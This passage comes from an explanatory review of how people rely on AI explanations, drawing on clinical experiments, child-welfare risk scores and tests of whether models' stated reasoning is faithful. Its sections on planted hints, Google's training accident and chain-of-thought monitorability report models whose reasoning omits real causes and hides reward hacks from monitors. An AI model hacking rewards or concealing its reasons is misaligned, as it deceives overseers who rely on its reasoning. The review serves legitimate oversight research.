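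The experiments also differ in design. Xu and colleagues showed every group the same classifier's diagnoses, so their experiment better tests what the text itself adds. But their prompt told GPT-4V to list only criteria it was certain of, so readers had little chance of finding any doubt in the explanations. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have made the explanations sound more confident. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 produced the diagnosis and the reasoning together, which is closer to how a doctor would use a chatbot.

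The readers differed too. The radiologists averaged almost 14 years of medical experience and were interpreting scans, their specialty. The primary care physicians were naming skin diseases from a photo, without the patient's history or an examination. Perhaps specialists can notice flaws in an argument that generalists miss. Testing this would require giving both groups the same cases and text.

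### Who answers first

A hospital also has to decide whether doctors should see the AI's answer before or after forming their own. Seeing it first could anchor them, so that they don't move far enough away from it. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, having people think first reduced how often they copied the AI's mistakes but left overall accuracy about the same.

Xu and colleagues also randomly assigned the order. Some participants answered alone and then saw the AI's advice. Others saw the advice with the photo, answered, and then reconsidered with the advice hidden. Final accuracy differed between the two orders by half a point for lay people and two points for physicians, and neither difference was statistically significant.

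Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice, because more people were deferential when the advice came first. Among lay people, the increase averaged 8.4 percentage points. Deference rose with all four types of explanation, but the increase was not significant for any of them. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with written explanations, and it could also be due to chance. These results also use the measure that can count someone as deferential for being wrong without help. They are a reason to study anchoring further, but they are weaker evidence than the accounts from Columbia and MIT imply.

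Another trial's results went slightly the other way. Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 doctors up to six written cases in an hour (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 2026). A customized GPT-4 gave its opinion either before or after the doctor answered. It could also produce a table of the doctor's diagnoses and its own, showing where they agreed and the evidence for and against each one. Other doctors graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them, giving points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

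| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors with AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Doctors with AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, since the trial was designed to detect only differences of about 10 points. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, a statistically significant difference.

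The result makes sense if the AI is usually better than the doctor, because a doctor anchored on good advice will usually do well. Anchoring is harmful when the advice is wrong, and the trial didn't deliberately include wrong advice. Even so, among doctors who got a second opinion, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases, though they rose in 52.

Everett and colleagues found that the AI could be anchored too. In the second-opinion group, doctors pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case, although the prompt told GPT-4 to analyse the case independently. In a sample of these cases, GPT-4's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in the first-opinion group, where GPT-4 hadn't seen the doctor's answers. A doctor who sees her diagnoses on GPT-4's list may take this as independent confirmation when GPT-4 has partly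 copied them. The software could avoid this by getting GPT-4's opinion from the case alone and showing it only after the doctor has answered.

In an earlier trial with the same cases, access to ordinary GPT-4 had not significantly improved doctors' scores. Everett and colleagues credit their customized system for the improvement, but their participants also had more experience with such tools. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The doctors' unaided scores were also taken from the second-opinion group's first answers, so some of that group's improvement may have come from looking at the case again.

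### Sources, contradictions, length and confidence

Generated text can also vary in ways that have little to do with the quality of its argument. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied which features of a language model's answers to factual questions affect whether people rely on them. They first watched people think aloud while using a model, then tested those features in an experiment with 308 people.

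Adding an explanation made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong, as it did among Xu and colleagues' lay participants. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanation contradicted itself, for example by saying that one city is larger than another and then giving the first a smaller population.

Sources probably help because they let people check a claim against something other than the model's own text, which is the reason Fok and Weld give. Doctors can sometimes do the same with the patient's record. In Everett and colleagues' trial, GPT-4's output described a patient as having a fever, and one doctor pointed out that the recorded temperature, 99.6°F, was too low to be a fever. GPT-4's next response agreed with the doctor. But the doctor could use the record to check only the temperature, not the diagnosis. A source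 is similarly limited if it supports one sentence of an explanation and the conclusion depends on several others.

Contradictions help readers only if models produce them mainly when the models are wrong. If developers train models to write more consistently without making them more accurate, readers will lose this warning sign.

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a model's answers to questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

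Length could therefore have affected the result of the radiology experiment, where the step-by-step output was three times as long as the plain diagnosis. Length alone can't explain the result, because the list was longer still and didn't improve accuracy. The three formats also differed in content and in how often GPT-4 was right, so the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed. A cleaner test would compare short and long versions of the same reasoning for the same diagnosis.

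**Stated confidence.** A language model assigns probabilities to its possible answers, which give some indication of how likely it is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues found that these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than people did after reading the model's explanations. The usual explanations therefore left out information that readers could have used. When the researchers reworded them to express doubt about answers with lower probabilities, people estimated more accurately how likely the model was to be right and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

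Making every explanation sound cautious would only have made people more suspicious of all the answers. However, the participants judged only how likely the answers were to be right, whereas a doctor who reads that the model is unsure must also decide whether to order another test.

### Older models

All three medical experiments used versions of GPT-4, and none of the experiments in this section tested a model from 2026. The radiologists took part in late 2025 but saw advice from a version of GPT-4 released in early 2024. Current models are much more capable, so the share of wrong diagnoses in these experiments is a poor guide to how often a doctor would see a wrong diagnosis today.

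People's reactions to a current model's mistakes are harder to predict. If the model is more accurate, following it more often will improve the average result, as the calculation for lay people shows. But its remaining mistakes may be harder to recognize, and it may write more fluent justifications for them. A new version of the radiology experiment could test this by having a current model write the explanations while keeping the same mix of right and wrong diagnoses.

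## Tests of whether a model's account of its own reasoning is true

A radiologist can check a model's step-by-step diagnosis against the scan. Developers and auditors often read a model's written reasoning to find out why it acted as it did. They have no comparable record to check that reasoning against, but they can experiment on the model.

The main test is to change something in the input, see whether the output changes, and check whether the model's account mentioned or predicted this. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so researchers run each version many times and compare how often each answer comes up.

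Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications, and one file contains a colleague's note saying "I'd turn this one down". An auditor runs the file 20 times, and the model refuses the loan 18 times. She deletes the note, runs the file 20 more times and gets 6 refusals, so the note accounts for about 12 of the original 18. If the model's reasoning mentioned the note in only 2 of those 18, then in at least 10 refusals it left out the note even though the note had changed the decision.

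An auditor can also test the reason the account gives. If the stated reason for refusing a loan is its 48-month term, a shorter term should lead to fewer refusals. If it doesn't, the stated reason is doubtful but not refuted. At the imaginary bank from the first section, for example, a shorter term wasn't enough by itself because the balance was also low. She therefore has to change the suspected causes together as well as separately.

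### Planted hints

In early tests, researchers planted hints in the prompt and checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned them. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, nudged GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, for example by having the user suggest one. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the reasoning almost never mentioned the nudge. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested newer models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

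An explanation can reliably mention a possible influence and still be wrong about whether it mattered. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had models judge who was in the wrong in personal stories from Reddit, after the user had stated an opinion. The models' verdicts always matched the user's opinion, but the opinion had changed the verdict in only half of the cases. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model from Anthropic, to explain the verdicts, it attributed them to the user's opinion every time, so it was right half the time, the same as an account that never mentioned the opinion.

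Planted hints also make the test narrow, because researchers know in advance which cause to look for. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 points with planted hints but by only 2 points on a more general set of questions.

### Mistakes in ordinary conversations

Karvonen and colleagues looked for odd behaviour in responses to real prompts, most of them from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Their software, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each prompt and has a language model flag anything unexpected. An AI agent then runs about 10 to 15 experiments to explain the behaviour. In each, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs. Finally, another model checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

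In one conversation, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain an animation script. The script contained a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by the first value, rounds down, and adds the second value. So randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9. It usually described each step of the arithmetic correctly and then stated a range that contradicted those steps.

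| Change to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what the two values do | 73% |
| Call the values "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs | 43% |
| Call the values "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Call the values "a" and "b" | 3% |

The agent concluded that Gemma had relied on the names "max" and "min" instead of the arithmetic. Gemma made the error less often as the names suggested limits less strongly, and the surrounding script made little difference.

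Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the agent's explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, so they scored other explanations only against the measured results of the experiments. They turned these results into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". A claim counted as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims were hard to dismiss because each was a guess the agent had chosen to test.

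### Tools that read the model's internals

An explanation of Gemma's behaviour should help someone predict which claims are true. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with language models as the predictors. Each predictor read the conversation and a claim and estimated how likely the claim was to be true. It then did the same with up to five uses of a tool that interprets activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They tested three tools:

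- **Activation oracle.** A language model trained to answer questions about activations.
- **Natural-language autoencoder (NLA).** A model that describes an activation in ordinary language.
- **Sparse autoencoder (SAE).** A model that breaks an activation down into a short list of features, each with a label.

The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely to be true than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table covers 1,294 claims about Gemma.

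| Predictor | Conversation only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse at predicting. The tools also didn't help with a second target model, or when the researchers allowed more uses per claim.

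One reason is that the tools' outputs described the edited feature and the behaviour but rarely connected them. For 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions stated the causal link in only three. The descriptions could also be misleading. When a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

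The NLA changed Opus's answers, mostly towards "this edit has no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on claims where the edit had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% where it didn't. The signal detection measure from the theory section, $d'$, went from about 1.26 to 1.21, so the NLA did not improve Opus's ability to tell which edits had an effect.

The same kinds of tools have helped in auditing games, where the planted behaviour often leaves unusual content in the model's activations, but in these conversations the cause was usually an ordinary part of the prompt. The result also provides little direct evidence about human auditors, since all the predictors were language models.

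An auditor who can rerun the model doesn't need a tool to predict these results, because a whole CHIVE investigation costs only one or two dollars. The tools matter more for questions that no simple edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognized a test. Karvonen and colleagues see their result as a bad sign for those harder cases, where nobody can check the tool's reports.

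### Asking the model afterwards

The simplest way to get an explanation is to ask the model why it did something. Karvonen and colleagues gave such explanations from two of Alibaba's Qwen models to five other language models. The explanations didn't help the five models predict the results of experiments.

The researchers then trained the Qwen models on explanations from CHIVE's investigations, which made the models' accounts more specific but often wrong. These accounts helped the weakest readers, but the strongest did worse with them than with the conversation alone. Mayne and colleagues (2026) had found that self-explanations do help readers predict a model's behaviour, but they studied models that classify cases from structured tables, where there may be fewer possible causes than in a long conversation.

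Training worked better when the models only had to say whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. Both Qwen models became about as good at this as Opus 4.8, which had no special training and read the same conversations as an outside observer.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks. They trained two small models on identical data about one of them, and the other model predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. The result was the same when the two swapped roles. Li and colleagues had found that models predicted themselves better, using the same two models and planted hints. The question therefore remains open, but so far there is little reason to give a model's account of itself more weight than a capable outsider's guess.

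### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

Written reasoning could be more reliable than an explanation given afterwards, because the model produces it before the answer. Karvonen and colleagues looked for failures in ordinary use by running the smaller Qwen model, Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched on.

One prompt asked the model to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses. In its reasoning, it attributed the choice to the show's popularity: "Phineas and Ferb was a big hit, so that's a good one". When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only four of 30 responses.

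In another case, the reasoning left out the decision altogether instead of giving a false cause for it. A user wanted an alternate history in which the American president Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". In 29 of 30 responses, the model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson instead. In 27 of the 30, the reasoning contained a plan for the timeline but nothing about how to portray him. Replacing Wilson's name with a fictional one reduced the peace-seeking portrayals to three of 30, which suggests that what the model had learned about the real Wilson overrode the request.

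Karvonen and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is.

### Google's training accident

Training can also change what a model writes about its behaviour without improving the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the task properly.

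Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that over a small training run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A developer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working and that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts. In fact it was probably taking more, and hiding a larger share of them. Suppose that at the start, 100 of 1,000 solutions contained a hack, and that hacks then rose by 26%, in line with the signs in the solutions. The reasoning would have mentioned 89 of the 100 hacks at the start and 80 of the 126 at the end. The number of unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46. (The 61% fall refers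 to words, not hacks. In this example, the number of hacks mentioned falls by only about 10%, so the reasoning may also have used fewer hacking-related words for each one.)

In a similar run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline. The run was not part of any production model's training, so the exact rates may not apply to Gemini 4 Argon. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

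### What makes reasoning more or less informative

Reasoning can become less informative even without such an accident. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two relevant abilities. One is solving problems without written reasoning, which lets a model leave out its steps. The other is controlling what the reasoning contains, for example by following an instruction to avoid a certain word.

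Models that predicted text better after their initial training were also better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some architecture changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding good outputs, could increase a model's control over its written reasoning, as could training on model-generated text. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies, but based on them it expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve.

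In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly poor at controlling their reasoning and that further training seemed to make them worse at it. Other reports from 2026 are less reassuring. By September, safety researchers were saying that OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text than earlier models, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026). *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, similarly concludes that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

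Developers may be able to train models to reason in ways that are easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a model when someone who reads its reasoning can predict its output better than someone who sees only the prompt. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for instance because earlier training had compressed it, and monitoring improved in all three. But reasoning can make an output perfectly predictable and still misstate its cause. Readers could tell from the sentence about *Phineas and Ferb* being a big hit exactly which show the model would pick, but the sentence gave the wrong reason for the choice.

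### Useful without being complete

Supporters of monitoring accept that written reasoning is incomplete. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, and recommend reading the reasoning alongside other safety methods. This is reasonable if reading the reasoning catches problems that people would otherwise miss, and *Monitoring Monitorability* found that it does. Monitors that read the reasoning outperformed those that saw only the model's actions. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, predictors also scored higher when the conversation included written reasoning (0.87 versus 0.81), although the two scores come from different sets of claims.

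Google's figures also partly support this position. In the example with 1,000 solutions, assume that the reasoning never mentions a hack when there isn't one. At the start, 10% of all solutions contain a hack, compared with 1.2% of the solutions whose reasoning doesn't mention one. At the end, the figures are 12.6% and 5.0%. Reading the reasoning is still worthwhile after the accident because it exposes almost two-thirds of the hacks. But a developer who still assumes a 1.2% risk when the reasoning doesn't mention a hack underestimates the danger by a factor of four. She can't discover this from the reasoning alone, so she has to inspect a sample of the solutions.

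When the reasoning mentions a hack, she can look for it in the solution. A stated reason is also worth testing if she can rerun the model. For example, testing one by moving *Phineas and Ferb* to the end of the list took one edit and 30 new responses.

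## Observations, surveys and incident records from the workplace

People at work can open an old scan, ask a colleague or ignore the AI, while participants in an experiment usually have to act on what the researchers show them. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes more than 500 hours of observing 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital in 2019. Three departments each had an AI tool that had done about as well as radiologists in published tests but gave no reasons for its results. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's result, and the two differed in most cases.

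The lung cancer specialists investigated these disagreements. Their tool drew circles on CT scans around possible nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. A radiologist would zoom in on a circle, change the contrast, look at older scans and scroll through the neighbouring images. Scrolling helped to tell nodules from blood vessels, because a vessel continues from one image to the next while a nodule stops abruptly. One doctor checked three circles he hadn't expected, rejected one and added the other two to his findings.

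The breast cancer specialists saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. Their tool often marked spots they had already judged harmless, so they usually glanced at the marks and dismissed them. One said, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it."

The third department estimated the age of children's bones by comparing an X-ray of the hand with a textbook that had one picture for each year of age. The AI gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months, and the radiologists did not know how it could be so precise. When they disagreed with it, they looked at the X-ray and the textbook again and nearly always kept their own answer.

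This fits Fok and Weld's argument that people benefit from AI when they can verify its answer. A circle on a CT scan shows a radiologist where to look, which an age in years and months does not, and the scan contains enough detail to settle many doubts. A heatmap might have helped, since the radiologists wanted to know whether the tool was relying on the wrist bones, which some of them thought less informative than the fingers. The software could have produced one, but the hospital hadn't installed that feature.

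Lebovitz and colleagues also point to time pressure and whether a tool reduced the doctors' uncertainty. They studied only three departments, too few to separate these causes. It's also unclear whether the breast specialists were wrong to ignore their tool, because the researchers rarely learned what happened to patients. In one case, a radiologist called a woman back because of a spot the AI hadn't marked, and a colleague later judged the spot benign. The AI may have been right not to mark the spot, but only the woman's long-term health could confirm it.

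### A risk score with a fault in it

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study what happens when a tool gives people the wrong score. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a model has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risks that a child will be removed from home or reported again. If the removal score is 18 or more, the software labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

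For over a year, the fault replaced some of the model's inputs with zeros. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most of the original scores were the same as the recalculated ones or close to them, but some were far off.

Workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. The difference was larger for cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15. Workers investigated almost 60% of these if the correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. The results of the investigations supported their choices, as the county later provided services in more than half of the investigated cases whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

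De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that workers were able to identify many of the wrong scores. But workers could have made decisions closer to the correct score than to the displayed one without noticing the error. The hotline's database still contained the correct records, so anyone who read them and gave the score little weight would have decided this way.

Workers paid some attention to the tool. Among cases whose correct score was in the mandatory range, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards. But this share was about the same whatever score the tool displayed, even when that score was more than 12 points too low. If the displayed score made no difference to these cases, it can't have caused the rise. Few scores were that far off, though, so the estimate for them may be imprecise.

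The study is good evidence that people with their own access to the records can protect a system against faulty inputs. It is weaker evidence that they can tell when a model with correct inputs is wrong, because the researchers mostly used the model's own corrected score as the standard.

The workers had no explanation of the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a display of the inputs might have led workers to notice the zeros and report the fault, or to trust the display and stop reading the records.

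### What the hotline workers knew

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) visited the same office to learn how workers decided when to override the tool. They observed or interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors.

Workers said they relied mainly on the details of the allegation, which the model received only as broad categories such as "neglect" or "parent/child conflict". They also had information about families that the model lacked. In one case, the score seemed high because the calculation included the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative, and the model had no information about the visit. Workers overrode the score in both cases.

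Workers also considered the reasons behind the data. A series of past reports raises the score, but workers recognized that some series came from separated parents repeatedly reporting each other, which didn't necessarily mean that the child was in danger.

The county told workers little about the model because it was concerned that they would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. So the workers investigated it themselves. They bet on what a score would be before running the tool, and discussed surprising results with colleagues. Some ran it twice, with and without a particular relative, to see how much that person contributed to the score, in effect making their own counterfactual explanations. The workers' guesses were often accurate, but the scores still regularly surprised them.

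These examples show the kind of knowledge a worker can add, but not how often it improves a decision. The researchers saw call screeners make only seven recommendations with the tool and supervisors make 14 decisions. The workers themselves judged which overrides had been justified.

Two statistical studies of the county examined racial disparities in decisions. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that workers' decisions had smaller disparities than the tool's recommendations. Rittenhouse (2026) found that introducing the tool reduced the differences between Black and White children in both investigations and removals from home. If both are right, workers with the tool treated the two groups more equally than either the tool alone or workers without it. Rittenhouse's analysis of wrong decisions also suggests that children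 in both groups were better off, which smaller disparities alone would not show.

### Explaining a score away

Interviews depend on people's memories of how they used a score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) instead analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, recorded soon after the county introduced a similar tool. Teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. Some teams, chosen at random, could see the risk score after they had reached a first decision.

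When a score agreed with their decision, caseworkers accepted it and moved on. The researchers found no case in which anyone questioned such a score. Scores in the middle of the range puzzled caseworkers. "That's a very neutral number for me", one said of a 12. The screen also showed the percentage of children at each score who were later removed from home. These percentages might have made a 12 easier to interpret, but the teams never discussed them.

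When a score conflicted with their decision, caseworkers looked for faults in the score. They said it gave too much weight to a family's past or to a single factor such as alcohol, or that it left out the context. Some of these objections were sound, since the tool had no information about the current allegation. Others came from misunderstanding how the tool worked. One caseworker thought a score was probably low because the family's only history was a drunk-driving charge, but this tool didn't use parents' criminal records.

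Like the laypeople who misread charts in Xuan and colleagues' study, the caseworkers invented a plausible account of the software, and this gave them a reason to keep their original decision. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the outcome. In one, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, but reconsidered how uncertain the evidence was after seeing a score of 16.

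The study didn't follow the children, so it can't show whether the caseworkers should have changed their minds more often. Eiermann and colleagues also found no statistical association between scores and decisions, which they take as confirmation that the scores had little influence. But if the caseworkers and the tool were both good at recognizing risk, they should often have agreed even without influencing each other. One possible reason they didn't is that the tool predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years, while the team had to decide whether the current allegation called for an investigation. The sample may also have been too small to detect an association.

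Decisions in Allegheny County aligned more closely with the tool's scores after it was introduced. Workers there needed permission to override the highest scores, whereas the Douglas County tool didn't require any particular action. An office's rules may therefore affect workers' reliance on a tool as much as the information it displays.

### Language models in clinics and software projects

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI tool over almost 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. The tool ran clinicians' notes through an OpenAI language model during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to read the model's comments when the signal was red. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment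 errors than those without it. Patients' reports of whether they had recovered didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

The clinicians worked first and saw criticism only when the model found a possible problem. This avoids the difficulty the breast cancer specialists had with marks on nearly every patient. The study didn't test the wording of the comments separately, so it shows the benefit of the whole system, not of its explanations.

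Programmers have an advantage over doctors because they can run AI-written code to see whether it works. But code that runs may still be hard to maintain or fail in unusual cases, so someone usually has to read it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 developers a total of 246 tasks from projects the developers knew well, and randomly chose which tasks allowed AI. The developers accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, partly because the developers spent time reviewing and correcting its code, but afterwards they believed AI had made them 20% faster.

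Coding models have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is a poor guide to current tools. The result is still a reason to be cautious about surveys, because experienced developers who had just done the work thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

### What users of explanations report

Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, most of them data scientists. The practitioners described using explanations to check models, but also to persuade managers and customers and to build trust between colleagues. An explanation can persuade people or build trust without being faithful to the model, provided that they find it convincing.

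Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 people about a recent project in which they had used post hoc explanations. Twenty-four worked in academia and six in industry. The most common goals were understanding patterns in data and increasing trust (58.8% each), followed by debugging or improving a model (52.9%). Only three people (8.8%) mentioned compliance with regulations. With so few respondents from industry, the survey doesn't show that companies rarely use explanations for compliance.

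About three-quarters of respondents said the explanations had helped them significantly or moderately, but 44.1% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. The table shows how respondents judged whether the explanations were correct. They could choose more than one answer.

| Method | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Compared the explanation with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Did sanity checks suited to the subject | 38.2% |
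| Used a quantitative measure | 35.3% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |
| Didn't check, but the explanation matched their expectations | 14.7% |
| Didn't check and weren't sure | 8.8% |

The last two rows total 23.5%, or eight people. The most popular method also has a problem, because comparing an explanation with expert knowledge mainly tests whether it is plausible. If a model relies on something irrelevant, a faithful explanation will look wrong to an expert, and a developer who rejects it will discard evidence of the fault she was looking for.

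People may still have been right that the explanations helped, since even a chart with inaccurate scores can draw attention to an error in the data. But Moshkovitz and colleagues note that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that Kaur and colleagues had found data scientists enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood.

Respondents also had little guidance in choosing a method. Those who used feature attributions named 16 techniques. More than half of all respondents picked a method because it was easy to use or well documented, and 29.4% because it had rigorous research behind it.

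Published research on explainability often doesn't show practitioners whether a method helps people do their work. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. By the model's count, 77% mainly proposed a new method and 56% reported tests of faithfulness, but only 11% reported a study with users. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 88% of them, so the percentages are approximate. They also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

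Nine other respondents had used only models simple enough to read directly. All nine said the models had helped, and seven said they had helped significantly. This is a better result than for post hoc explanations, but these respondents may have had easier problems or preferred simple models from the start.

### What people would do with an explanation

Most experiments record only whether a person follows the AI or overrides it, but people at work have other options. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) asked nine doctors to imagine using AI recommendations to choose a drug dose, and five computer science teachers to imagine using them to place students in courses. Each person looked at a mock screen and described what information they would want and what they would do with it.

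The researchers sorted the answers into 12 kinds of information and 60 actions. Some actions took place in the software, such as opening a patient's record or requesting more information about the AI. Others involved people, such as calling a pharmacist or talking to a student's parents. A third group was changes in belief. One doctor, asked what they would do after learning which variables the model had used, answered, "I think I would trust the application more."

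That last response is worrying in light of the experiments on overreliance, since a list of variables doesn't show that the recommended dose is right. Calling the pharmacist could catch a wrong dose, a benefit that an experiment offering only "accept" and "reject" would not measure. However, nobody in the study had a real patient waiting. A doctor who says she would call the pharmacist may not do so at the end of a long shift, just as the breast cancer specialists didn't examine every mark.

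### Judging explanations by the thousand

Developers of language models may have to assess thousands of generated explanations, too many to read. For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners about how they assess explanations. Five worked at large technology companies, where automated scoring was almost always the default. The academics were more willing to have people rate a small sample and compare the ratings with the automated scores.

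One such score applies to explanations of answers about images. It measures the share of an explanation's claims about the image that a second model confirms. An explanation can score perfectly and still leave out the detail that determines the answer. The second model can also misread the image, so a low score may reflect an error in the scoring rather than in the explanation.

Participants found the scores hard to interpret. One said that in usual practice "we do not inspect every example", and called sampling unsatisfactory. Another said, "if the score is aligned with my judgment, then I trust it." The Douglas County caseworkers treated risk scores similarly. In both cases, a person who checks a score only when it surprises her will miss the errors that she and the scoring model both make.

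Hossain and colleagues built a program that displays the scores alongside the evidence behind them, and tested it with 16 researchers and practitioners. Participants flagged more possible problems when using the program than when using a spreadsheet-like display. We would also need to know how many of these problems were real to tell whether participants had become better at judging explanations.

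The interviews covered only nine people, three of whom had never had to evaluate explanations, only similar texts such as translations. The interviews show how some specialists work, but not how common each practice is.

### Who says they check

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI in their jobs at least once a week. Respondents described 936 tasks and said whether they had thought critically while doing them, for example by checking the output against other sources. People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more.

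The survey can't show that trust in AI makes people careless, because people may reasonably trust AI more on simple tasks that need less checking. The survey also recorded only the checking that people remembered and were willing to report.

### Errors that reached the reader

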